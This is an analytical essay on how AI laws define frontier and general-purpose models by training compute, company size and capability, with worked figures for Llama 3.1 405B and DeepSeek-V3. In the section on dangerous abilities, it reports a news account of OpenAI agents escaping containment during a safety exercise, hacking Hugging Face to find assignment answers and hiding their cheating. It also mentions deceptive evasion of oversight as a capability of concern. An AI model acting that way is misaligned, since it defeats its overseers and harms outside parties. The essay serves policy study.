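Article 51(2) of the AI Act has a different form. A general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when its training took more than 10^25 operations. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it is they that put a model in the systemic-risk class. The law therefore goes from the number to the class in two steps:

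*C* > 10^25 → presumed high-impact capabilities → systemic-risk class

The training compute figure is only evidence here, but it decides the matter unless the provider has better evidence. A provider whose model falls below the threshold, for example at 9 × 10^24 operations, gets no presumption in its favour.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a provider seeking to rebut the presumption should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size and training data. The provider's arguments must succeed in "manifestly calling into question this presumption". Before rejecting them, the Commission has to send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply.

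A provider that accepts that its model is among the most capable cannot gain an exemption by claiming that safeguards have made it harmless. The Commission's position is that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. Safeguards can help the provider carry out those duties.

Meta could argue that newer models are now far more capable than Llama 3.1 405B. The guidelines support this argument because the Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "the most advanced models" to change. It asks whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. But the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, which counts against Meta because Llama 3.1 405B was trained with almost four times the threshold amount of compute.

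If Meta and the Commission argued about this, the dispute need not be verbal. They could drop the phrase "systemic risk" and still disagree about how Llama 3.1 405B compares with the best current models, a question they could test. In California, once the two sides agreed on the number of operations and on whether the model was general enough to be a foundation model, they could disagree only about whether the legislature had chosen a good definition.

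### The lower number for general-purpose models

The European class of general-purpose models is much wider, and the AI Act defines it without a numerical threshold. It covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission thought listing those tasks was infeasible, so it used training compute and the type of output as signs of generality.

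The Commission derived the figure of 10^23 indirectly from recital 98 of the Act. Under that recital, a model should be considered general if it was trained on a large amount of data and has at least a billion *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with roughly a billion parameters and got figures from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23.

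Two of the eight models show that a model with more parameters can take less compute to train. One has 3.8 billion parameters but took only 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which is below the Commission's threshold. The other has just 600 million parameters but took about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, which is above the threshold, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. The Commission preferred compute because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single figure.

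The Commission considers the type of output because, in its view, language gives a model a wider range of abilities than any other output does. A model that produces text or speech can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission also included models that make images or video from text, since people can use them for many purposes. A chess program or a climate model fails this part of the test however much compute its developer used.

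A model can meet both the compute and output criteria and still not count as general-purpose. The Commission excludes a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold, because it can do only one job, even though it produces text. A music generator can also meet both criteria, because the Commission counts sung lyrics as speech, but it is excluded if it can only make music. In these cases the Commission returns to the wording of the Act and considers how many kinds of task the model can do.

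### Which operations count

The American definitions count the compute used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a narrower set of examples, and *reinforcement learning* adjusts a model by rewarding good results. If a developer uses 9.5 × 10^25 operations in the main run and another 6 × 10^24 in fine-tuning, the total is 1.01 × 10^26, and the model is a frontier model. If only the main run counted, the model would fall outside the category.

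The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, uses "substantial modification" where the states use "material modifications". It defines the phrase as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This definition makes sense as a trigger for a new safety report, but less sense in a rule for counting compute, because releasing a model's weights takes no training. If the definition is applied literally, a further round of training might not count toward the total if it was neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning and did not change how the company deployed the model, though the drafters probably didn't intend that.

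None of the American definitions mentions *synthetic data*, which is training material that an AI model generates. Suppose a company spends 3 × 10^25 operations generating examples and 8 × 10^25 training a new model on them. The new model is a frontier model only if generating the examples counts as part of the "original training run", which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The company and the state's lawyers could agree about every operation performed and still disagree about this. Their dispute would be verbal in Chalmers's broad sense, but not merely verbal, since the company's duties would depend on the outcome.

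The EU's legislators dealt with the question in recital 111, which lists "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" among the activities that count. Pre-training is the main run on a large body of data. The European Commission added a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and then worked through particular cases:

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
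|---|---|
| Anything that directly updates the model's parameters | Testing the model, including attempts to attack it |
| Generating private synthetic data, including examples the provider throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into the final one | Training a "parent" model that the provider uses to teach the final one |
| | Research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something |
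| | Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning |

If a provider generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. The rule about parent models favours the provider, because a model's total doesn't include the compute used to train its parent. In *distillation*, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which passes on some of the larger model's ability with relatively little compute. If a company trained a parent with 2 × 10^26 operations and then a smaller model with 5 × 10^24, the smaller model would be below the European threshold, unless the private data that the parent generated for it took enough compute to make up the difference.

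For the lower threshold, 10^23, the Commission counts only operations that directly update the parameters. Compute used to generate synthetic data can therefore count toward the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 one.

These ways of counting can give very different totals. Alexander Erben and colleagues show this with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in a 2025 study with the same title as Heim and Koessler's paper, *Training Compute Thresholds*, written for the Commission's research centre. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so a count of parameter updates alone would leave out more than 99% of the operations. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but developers now train language models in similar ways.

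Erben and colleagues propose counting an operation if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's search would count, because the games it produced were useful mainly for training that version of the program. Compute used to generate data that other developers could reuse would not count. The Commission's rule instead depends on whether the data are public, so a provider that generates reusable data but keeps them private must count the compute.

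This disagreement is more than verbal, because even if the two sides dropped the word "training", they would still have to decide which operations best indicate a model's capabilities and how much record-keeping to ask of companies. Erben and colleagues think any definition will need revising, since each one gives developers a reason to find methods that comply with it but defeat its purpose.

### Counting Llama 3.1 405B in two ways

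The European Commission describes two methods of estimating training compute. The first starts from the model's design. For large language models of the ordinary kind, the formula is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 comes from the arithmetic for each token. To make a prediction, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, which makes two operations. Working back through the model to see how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

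Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is the figure Meta published.

The second method starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is how long they ran in seconds, *H* is the most operations each could do per second, and *U* is *utilisation*, the share of that maximum they achieved on average. *N* × *L* is the total chip time, which Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 puts at 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. In a worked example for another model, the Commission took the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations per second and assumed a utilisation of 50%. With the same assumptions, the result for Llama 3.1 405B is

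(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 5.5 × 10^25

The second estimate is about 45% higher than the first, which is close to the average difference of about 1.4 times that Erben and colleagues found when they compared the two methods on 23 estimates. They recommend that providers report both figures and use the geometric mean, which for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 4.6 × 10^25. All three numbers lie between 10^25 and 10^26, so the choice of method doesn't change how Europe or California classifies the model.

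Most of the uncertainty in the hardware estimate comes from utilisation. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and an outsider usually has to guess how much. The two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B would agree if the chips had averaged about 35% of their peak speed instead of 50%. If they had somehow averaged more than 91%, its training compute would have passed 10^26 operations, and it would count as a frontier model under California law.

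Chip time can also include operations that the Commission doesn't require providers to count. To save memory, for example, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed. A hardware estimate that includes this recomputation will tend to be too high.

The formula also undercounts compute in some ways. The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B leaves out everything after the main training run. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that supervised fine-tuning used about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, or 1% of the main run, which hardly matters. But they report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 after the main run. Leaving out a share that large could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

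*D* has to count tokens each time they are used in training. One of the Commission's eight reference models had a training set of 61 billion tokens, which its developer went through 164 times, so *D* is about 10 trillion. The formula also assumes that every token passes through the whole model. In *mixture-of-experts* models, each token uses only some of the parameters, so multiplying by all of them overestimates the compute.

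Two engineers who estimate the training compute of the same Meta model at 3.8 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 operations may disagree only about what "training compute" means. If one includes repeated calculations and the other doesn't, they can stop using the term, list the operations by type, and find that they agree. But if they disagree about how fast the chips ran, their dispute is factual, and they need Meta's records to settle it.

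For the European threshold, a provider may use any method it believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. The American definitions specify neither a method nor a margin, so in a close case a court would have to decide which estimate to accept.

The American texts also count a slightly broader set of operations. They cover "integer or floating-point operations", while Article 51(2) covers only floating-point ones. Developers already use less precise numbers to save time, and the Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. If developers came to do much of their training with integers, the European threshold, read literally, would exclude that work.

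Regulators also have to consider whether a company is reporting its training compute honestly. Erben and colleagues want both estimates partly because a wide gap between them could show that a company has left something out. A regulator could also compare a model's test results with its reported compute and investigate models that perform surprisingly well for the compute reported. Cloud companies have records that could be used to estimate the size of a training run, but Erben and colleagues think it unclear whether the AI Act gives the EU authority to see them. The Commission did not adopt the proposal for two estimates, and providers can choose which method to use.

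### When another company modifies the model

Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B and train it further, which raises the question of who is responsible for the resulting model. The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

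The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number so as to treat large and small models alike. Its reasoning follows from the formula for training compute. If a company trains an existing model on *D*₂ new tokens, and the original developer used *D*₁, then

(6 × *P* × *D*₂) / (6 × *P* × *D*₁) = *D*₂ / *D*₁

Because the number of parameters cancels out, the rule for an ordinary language model in effect depends on whether the company used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. For Llama 3.1 405B, that means more than 5.2 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large and says the rule is mainly for the future.

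If a company modifying a model doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original developer used, the Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model. A developer that doesn't publish its figure can therefore create legal obligations for companies that modify its model. A company could put 5 × 10^24 operations into modifying Llama 3.1 405B without becoming a provider, because Meta has published its figure. If it did the same to an equally large model whose developer had published nothing, it would become the provider of a systemic-risk model and have to notify the Commission.

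California law defines the model and the developer separately. A modified model's compute total includes the original training run, even if another company carried it out, so a start-up that lightly adapts an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations has a frontier model. On the natural reading, however, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, so the start-up has none of a frontier developer's duties. The Illinois wording is less clear, because "using computing power that meets" the specification could refer to all the training in the model's history.

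The European and Californian approaches classify a company differently when it makes a large but not enormous modification to a model. If a company adds 5 × 10^25 operations of training to an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26, it has added more than a third of the original compute, so in Europe it becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model, with all the duties that follow. In California the modified model, at 1.7 × 10^26 operations, is a frontier model, but the company is not a frontier developer.

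## Whether training compute picks out the right models

Counting rules this detailed are justified only if the models above a threshold are mostly the ones that worry legislators. Researchers disagree about whether they are. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some favour compute thresholds if governments design them well, some would avoid them because they consider them poor proxies for risk, and some would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

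### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but concede that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". Their argument rests mostly on timing, since a developer can estimate compute before there is a model to test. A regulator who knows the planned compute can ask for strong security during training, when thieves might already try to copy the model. After training, the cloud company that rented out the chips can confirm how much compute the developer used without seeing the model's design or data. Developers also can't easily evade the measure, because using less compute with the same methods would produce a weaker model.

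Regulators also use rough filters outside AI. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to society. A user count is a poor measure of how harmful a platform is, but it is easy to check, and the risk assessment comes afterwards. Heim and Koessler want compute to work the same way, with test results rather than the operation count determining which safeguards a model needs. They also think that the cruder a proxy is, the less regulators should require based on it alone, and that stricter duties call for higher thresholds.

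Training compute also tracks the cost of training, so a compute threshold helps keep universities and start-ups out of the category. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark estimated the cost of reaching each threshold at roughly early 2024 rates. A run of 10^25 operations would take about 3.5 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $7 million at $2 an hour. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, for a total of $10.4 million. The same calculation for 10^26 gives $104 million. Very few companies had spent that much on a single run, but many had spent more than $10 million, so Clark predicted that the EU, which uses the lower threshold, would regulate far more companies than it expected.

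### Strong models below the line

Defenders of thresholds point out that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made this argument when GPT-4 was the leading model. The pattern can hold even if other strong models, such as DeepSeek-V3, fall far below the thresholds.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the usual formula gives

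6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The later training that produced DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 brings the total to about 4 × 10^24 operations. Llama 3.1 405B took more than eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, yet DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat it on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report. Ranking the two models by compute would therefore put them in the wrong order. Only the European rules would let a regulator add DeepSeek-V3 to the category even though it falls below the threshold.

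Some months earlier, Sara Hooker had argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that cases like this were becoming normal. At the time, she led a research lab at Cohere, which had its own objections to thresholds. On a public leaderboard of open models, she found that the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer had risen from an average score of about 39% to about 77% in two years. More and more large models scored below the best small ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, easily beat Falcon 180B, which had more than twenty times as many parameters.

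These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because Hooker ranked the models by parameters, while the thresholds are set in operations. A small model trained on a lot of text uses more training compute than its size suggests. The DeepSeek comparison doesn't have this problem.

Hooker also objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Her best example of a badly placed threshold is the lower one, 10^23, that Biden's executive order set for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences. Within months, this threshold was both overinclusive and underinclusive. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold without posing any clear new danger. Galactica could also work with biological sequences, but because it was trained mainly on other data, only the general threshold of 10^26 would have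 applied to it.

Heim and Koessler object that Hooker neglects the difference between using a compute threshold to select models for further scrutiny and using it to decide which models are dangerous. Even with that distinction, Hooker and her critics disagree about how many dangerous models the threshold would miss and how fast the relationship between compute and capability is weakening. Heim and Koessler expected any change in that relationship to be gradual.

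In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Within months of o1's release, o1-mini's successor, o3-mini, equalled the full-size o1 at both. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think that o1-mini was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and that o3-mini probably was too.

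### What the count leaves out

Better algorithms are one reason for these results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a 2024 study found that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of between two and six each year. The older estimate, that efficiency doubles every nine months, is about 2.5-fold a year, near the slow end of that range. At the fast end, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25 about fifteen months later. The training compute of the largest models has also grown about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold therefore misses more models of a given ability over time, and it covers more models that are no longer among the leading ones.

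It is unclear whether efficiency improves simply with time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains from 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformers used in today's language models. The other was the "Chinchilla" recipe, under which developers train smaller models on more data. If the total gain had been a hundredfold, these changes would account for a factor of about 58 and everything else for less than a factor of two.

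Both changes help more at larger scales. If that pattern holds, a developer with a small budget gains less from new algorithms than the average suggests, and a threshold would take longer to start missing capable models from small developers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress by looking for models that match earlier ones with less compute, but it had too few models to test whether the rate of progress depends on scale.

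Researchers combine compute and efficiency in a measure called *effective compute*. It is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain over the older methods

On any test where DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B score the same, DeepSeek-V3's effective compute relative to Meta's methods is 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the amount Meta needed to train Llama. This is above the European threshold, though DeepSeek-V3's actual training compute was a third of that threshold. On a test where DeepSeek-V3 did worse than Llama, its effective compute would be lower.

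Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute, partly because its value depends on the choice of test. It also can't be measured until the model exists, and a company that reported it would reveal how efficient its methods were. They suggest it could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance if researchers agreed on a standard set of tests. For now, they think it is more useful inside companies, which know their own methods.

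A distilled model gets some of its ability from compute used to train another model. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, note that New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, dealt with this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model. California's definition, whose wording New York later adopted, has no such clause. The December version would have covered small but capable models distilled from a frontier model, but also distilled models too weak to do much harm.

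Developers and users can also improve results by spending more compute when a model answers a question (*inference compute*). Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they have more time to work. It can also be cheap to run many copies at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. They judged in July 2025 that inference compute and the techniques that exploit it were likely to contribute as much as training compute to leading models' capabilities. Even so, *Beyond Training* found in September 2026 that no existing threshold regime attached any duty to inference compute.

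Training has also changed. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the main run, partly because later training usually added little compute. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that training after the main run took 10 to 20% of total training compute, and many people expected that share to grow.

As a partial answer to these problems, Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators lower the threshold to allow for improvements made after the main training run. This works if the improvements help all models about equally, because the ranking by compute then still holds. They expected it to hold, since some of these techniques work better on larger models. The performance of o1-mini and o3-mini suggests that the ranking doesn't always hold, even among models from one company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) cites pre-training compute as a good example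 of how a proxy can go wrong.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that regulators will also have less warning of what new models can do if more progress comes from sources other than larger training runs. While larger runs were the main source of progress, a government could watch who was buying chips and electricity and roughly predict what the next model would be able to do.

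### Measuring the company

Legislators have responded to these problems by adding other tests to the compute threshold, most of which measure money. The simplest is a cost floor, like the $100 million in the final version of SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years. On that trend, $100 million, which bought about 10^26 operations in early 2024, would buy twice as many in 2026 and four times as many in 2028. A cost floor therefore raises the effective compute threshold automatically as computing gets cheaper, which spares smaller companies. But it doesn't cover strong models that are cheap to train, like DeepSeek-V3.

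Other tests use the company's revenue or its research spending. In California every frontier developer has some duties, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a company-wide framework for managing catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, has three tiers. Its House text counts a company's money together with its affiliates' over the past 36 months.

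| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Size test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None, beyond training a model above 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside audit every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Pay a licensed independent body to assess its safety continuously |

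In June 2026, Anthropic, the AI company that Clark co-founded, proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and pass one of two money tests: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic adds that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the company has since shared with members of Congress a draft federal bill based on the framework.

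Dean Ball, who joined the White House's science and technology office after co-writing the proposal, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would go further and regulate companies based on their spending on advanced AI rather than on the models they train. They suggest, for example, covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. They compare AI with finance, where American regulators supervise banks and insurers as institutions because the products change quickly and one failure inside a firm can make a safe product dangerous. A drug, by contrast, takes years to develop, and events at the factory don't make it riskier after it ships.

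They also argue that some dangers don't come from any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. A model-based rule can miss these cases, as well as the risk from a strong model working with a weaker one that knows more biology. Under a company-based rule, no one would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, which matters if a developer must publish a report for each new model. The developer could instead report at regular intervals, and also whenever it made a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability.

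The approach still depends on definitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause counts only spending on models meant to show reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", along with other general abilities. That is close to what Shane Legg means by "minimal AGI", and the experience of OpenAI and Microsoft suggests how hard such a phrase can be to apply when money depends on it. The problem would be smaller here, because frontier companies probably spend far more than $1 billion and plainly aim at general abilities. But it would matter for a company that spent $1.2 billion, part of it on specialised systems.

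Four imaginary companies, each with steady finances for the past three years, show how the tests differ.

| Company | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $10 billion a year, spends $8 billion on AI research, has a 3 × 10^26 model | All duties | All duties | Covered | Covered |
| Earns nothing yet, spends $2 billion, has a 2 × 10^26 model | Basic duties | Basic duties | Covered | Covered |
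| Earns $2 billion, spends $3 billion, largest model is 8 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Earns $100 million, spends $200 million, has a strong model at 5 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The FRONTIER Act requires both high revenue and high spending for anything beyond basic duties, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, like the second company, stays in the lowest tier. Under Anthropic's proposal, either high revenue or high spending is enough. A spending test also covers the third company's smaller models because of the company's budget. The fourth company meets none of the tests, although its model could be as strong as DeepSeek-V3.

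Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this gap. They write that if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the leaders, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough, and that they have no "very good answer" for the rest. They suggest spending heavily on protecting infrastructure against attack, which would help no matter who had trained the model. Company-based tests therefore cover some of the models that compute thresholds wrongly leave out, mainly small models from large laboratories.

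### Two disputes without their words

DeepSeek-V3 is not a frontier model under Californian law, because it was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 operations and the threshold is 10^26. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so DeepSeek-V3 could have counted when it came out. Its status may be less clear under the definition in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which requires a frontier system to match or exceed the most advanced models.

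These three know how many operations DeepSeek used and how the model scored. Like the engineer and the lawyer who argued over Llama 3.1 405B, they can agree about the model once they stop using the word "frontier", so that part of the dispute is verbal.

But the researcher may want a law that covers models like DeepSeek-V3, and the lawyer may not. They would then disagree even if they stopped using the word. The researcher might think that a model that does as well as the leading models on general tests can probably help someone plan a cyberattack just as much. The lawyer might doubt this, and evaluators could test it. The lawyer might also think that most developers of such models are small companies for whom safety reports would cost more than they are worth. Even if the researcher and the lawyer agreed on the danger and the cost, they might weigh the two differently, which would be a disagreement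 about values.

Some of the apparent conflict between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations disappears if we drop the labels "frontier" and "systemic risk" and ask which developers should have to do what. American law uses both figures, for different purposes. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a US Treasury rule, in effect since January 2025, that prohibits certain investments in Chinese AI companies if they involve a system trained with more than 10^25 operations, and requires investors to report some others above 10^23. The state safety laws use 10^26. Anthropic called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and proposed 10^25 nine months later. The two positions are compatible because the later proposal exempts companies below a certain size.

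If two people have the same duties and developers in mind, however, a dispute over the number is not verbal. In 2024 Heim and Koessler described models between 10^25 and 10^26 as the leading models of the time. A supporter of 10^25 could say that these models already showed warning signs of dangerous abilities and that governments should check the companies' own assessments. A supporter of 10^26 could answer that existing models were understood well enough, and that regulators should save their few experts for models stronger than any before. They would also disagree about how much the duties would burden developers. At Clark's prices, duties costing $1 million would add about 10% to the compute bill for a 10^25 model and 1% for a 10^26 model. The number of models covered matters too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would be above 10^25 by the end of 2028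 and 81 above 10^26.

People who disagree about a compute threshold may also want it to track different things. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year after mid-2024, they reached between 2.5 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^27 operations by mid-2026. Someone who chose 10^26 to examine only unprecedented models should now want a higher threshold. But better algorithms can produce a model as capable as the leaders of 2024 with less compute, so someone who chose 10^25 to cover every such model should now want a lower one. Their thresholds would be further apart than before, even though neither had changed their mind about anything else.

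## Definitions by capability

A *capability criterion* places a system in a legal category by what it can do, so it tracks ability more directly than a compute threshold does. Legislators have asked whether a system has dangerous abilities, whether it is as good as the best other models, and whether it is as good as people.

### Dangerous abilities

Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110 paired its interim compute test with a longer definition of a "dual-use foundation model". According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, this definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and usable in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples:

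- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many kinds of target;
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

A model met the definition even if its maker had added safeguards to block these uses. Users can sometimes bypass safeguards, or remove them from a model they have downloaded, so the definition was based on what the model could do without them.

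These abilities are hard to test for. To show that a model makes weapons substantially more accessible to non-experts, evaluators would have to compare people who had the model with similar people who had only a search engine, then decide how large a difference was "substantial". Deception may be easier to recognise, but often only afterwards. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating.

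The definition also left out some dangerous systems. A specialised tool like MegaSyn, the drug-discovery program, would not meet the requirement of wide use, even if it were very good at designing poisons.

Companies did not have to apply this definition, because the interim compute test determined which models they had to report until the Department of Commerce wrote its own conditions. Under that test, a company would have had to report a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, but not a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that could help a novice build a weapon. The capability test was in effect an instruction to the department about what its conditions should target.

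### Comparison with other models

The EU's legislators gave capability more legal weight. Article 51(1) of the AI Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class, whatever its training compute, if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Evaluators can establish this with appropriate technical methods, including benchmarks. The European Commission can also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

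The Commission has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when it makes such a decision. They include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The number of users does not measure capability, but it is on the list because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on the EU market that come from a model's reach. The Commission could therefore put a very popular model in the class even if it was somewhat less capable than the leading models.

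The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model of 2024 on common benchmarks. But according to Heim and Koessler, the leading models of 2024 were still below 10^26 operations, so a developer might have had to guess how a 10^26-operation model would have performed.

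After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, members of the State Assembly replaced the comparison with a cost floor:

May 2024 version = above 10^26 operations, or as good as a 10^26 model of 2024

Final version = above 10^26 operations, and more than $100 million to train

Adding an alternative with "or" can only add models to a class, while adding a condition with "and" can only remove them. The cost floor removed nothing in 2024, but the two versions would have covered different models as computing got cheaper. The table assumes that the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, as in the estimate Heim and Koessler cite, and that the compute threshold stays at 10^26.

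| Model | May 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations in 2024, about $200 million | In | In |
| 2 × 10^26 operations in 2028, about $50 million | In | Out |
| 5 × 10^24 operations in 2028, about $1 million, as good as a 10^26 model of 2024 | In | Out |

The final bill would have let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027, but not the minimum training cost. Even if the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^24 operations to cover efficient models, the bill would have excluded those that cost less than $100 million to train.

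### Comparison with people

Some members of Congress have defined "superintelligence" by comparison with human beings. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, did so in September 2025 in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate). A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence. Their wording changed within three weeks, from the summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) to the release reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* (Orlando Advocate).

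| Text | Compared with people | Across | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Matches or exceeds | Most domains or tasks | And can work alone for long periods, and might modify itself in ways that escape human control |
| Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds | A broad range of domains or tasks | Or could disempower humanity |
| Sanders–Casar release, 23 September 2026 | Exceeds | Most domains | Or could destroy or disempower humanity |

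Whether a definition joins its tests with "and" or "or" matters here too. A system might do most mental work as well as people do but go off task if left unsupervised for a day. It would not be superintelligence under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because it fails one of three required tests, but it would be under the first Sanders–Casar wording. Because it matches people but doesn't surpass them, it would qualify under the second wording only if it could disempower humanity.

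None of the texts specifies whose performance is the benchmark. "Human cognitive performance" could mean that of a typical person, a specialist or the best specialist alive. The first Sanders–Casar wording would ban something close to what Shane Legg calls minimal AGI if the benchmark is a typical person, but only far more capable systems if it is the best specialists.

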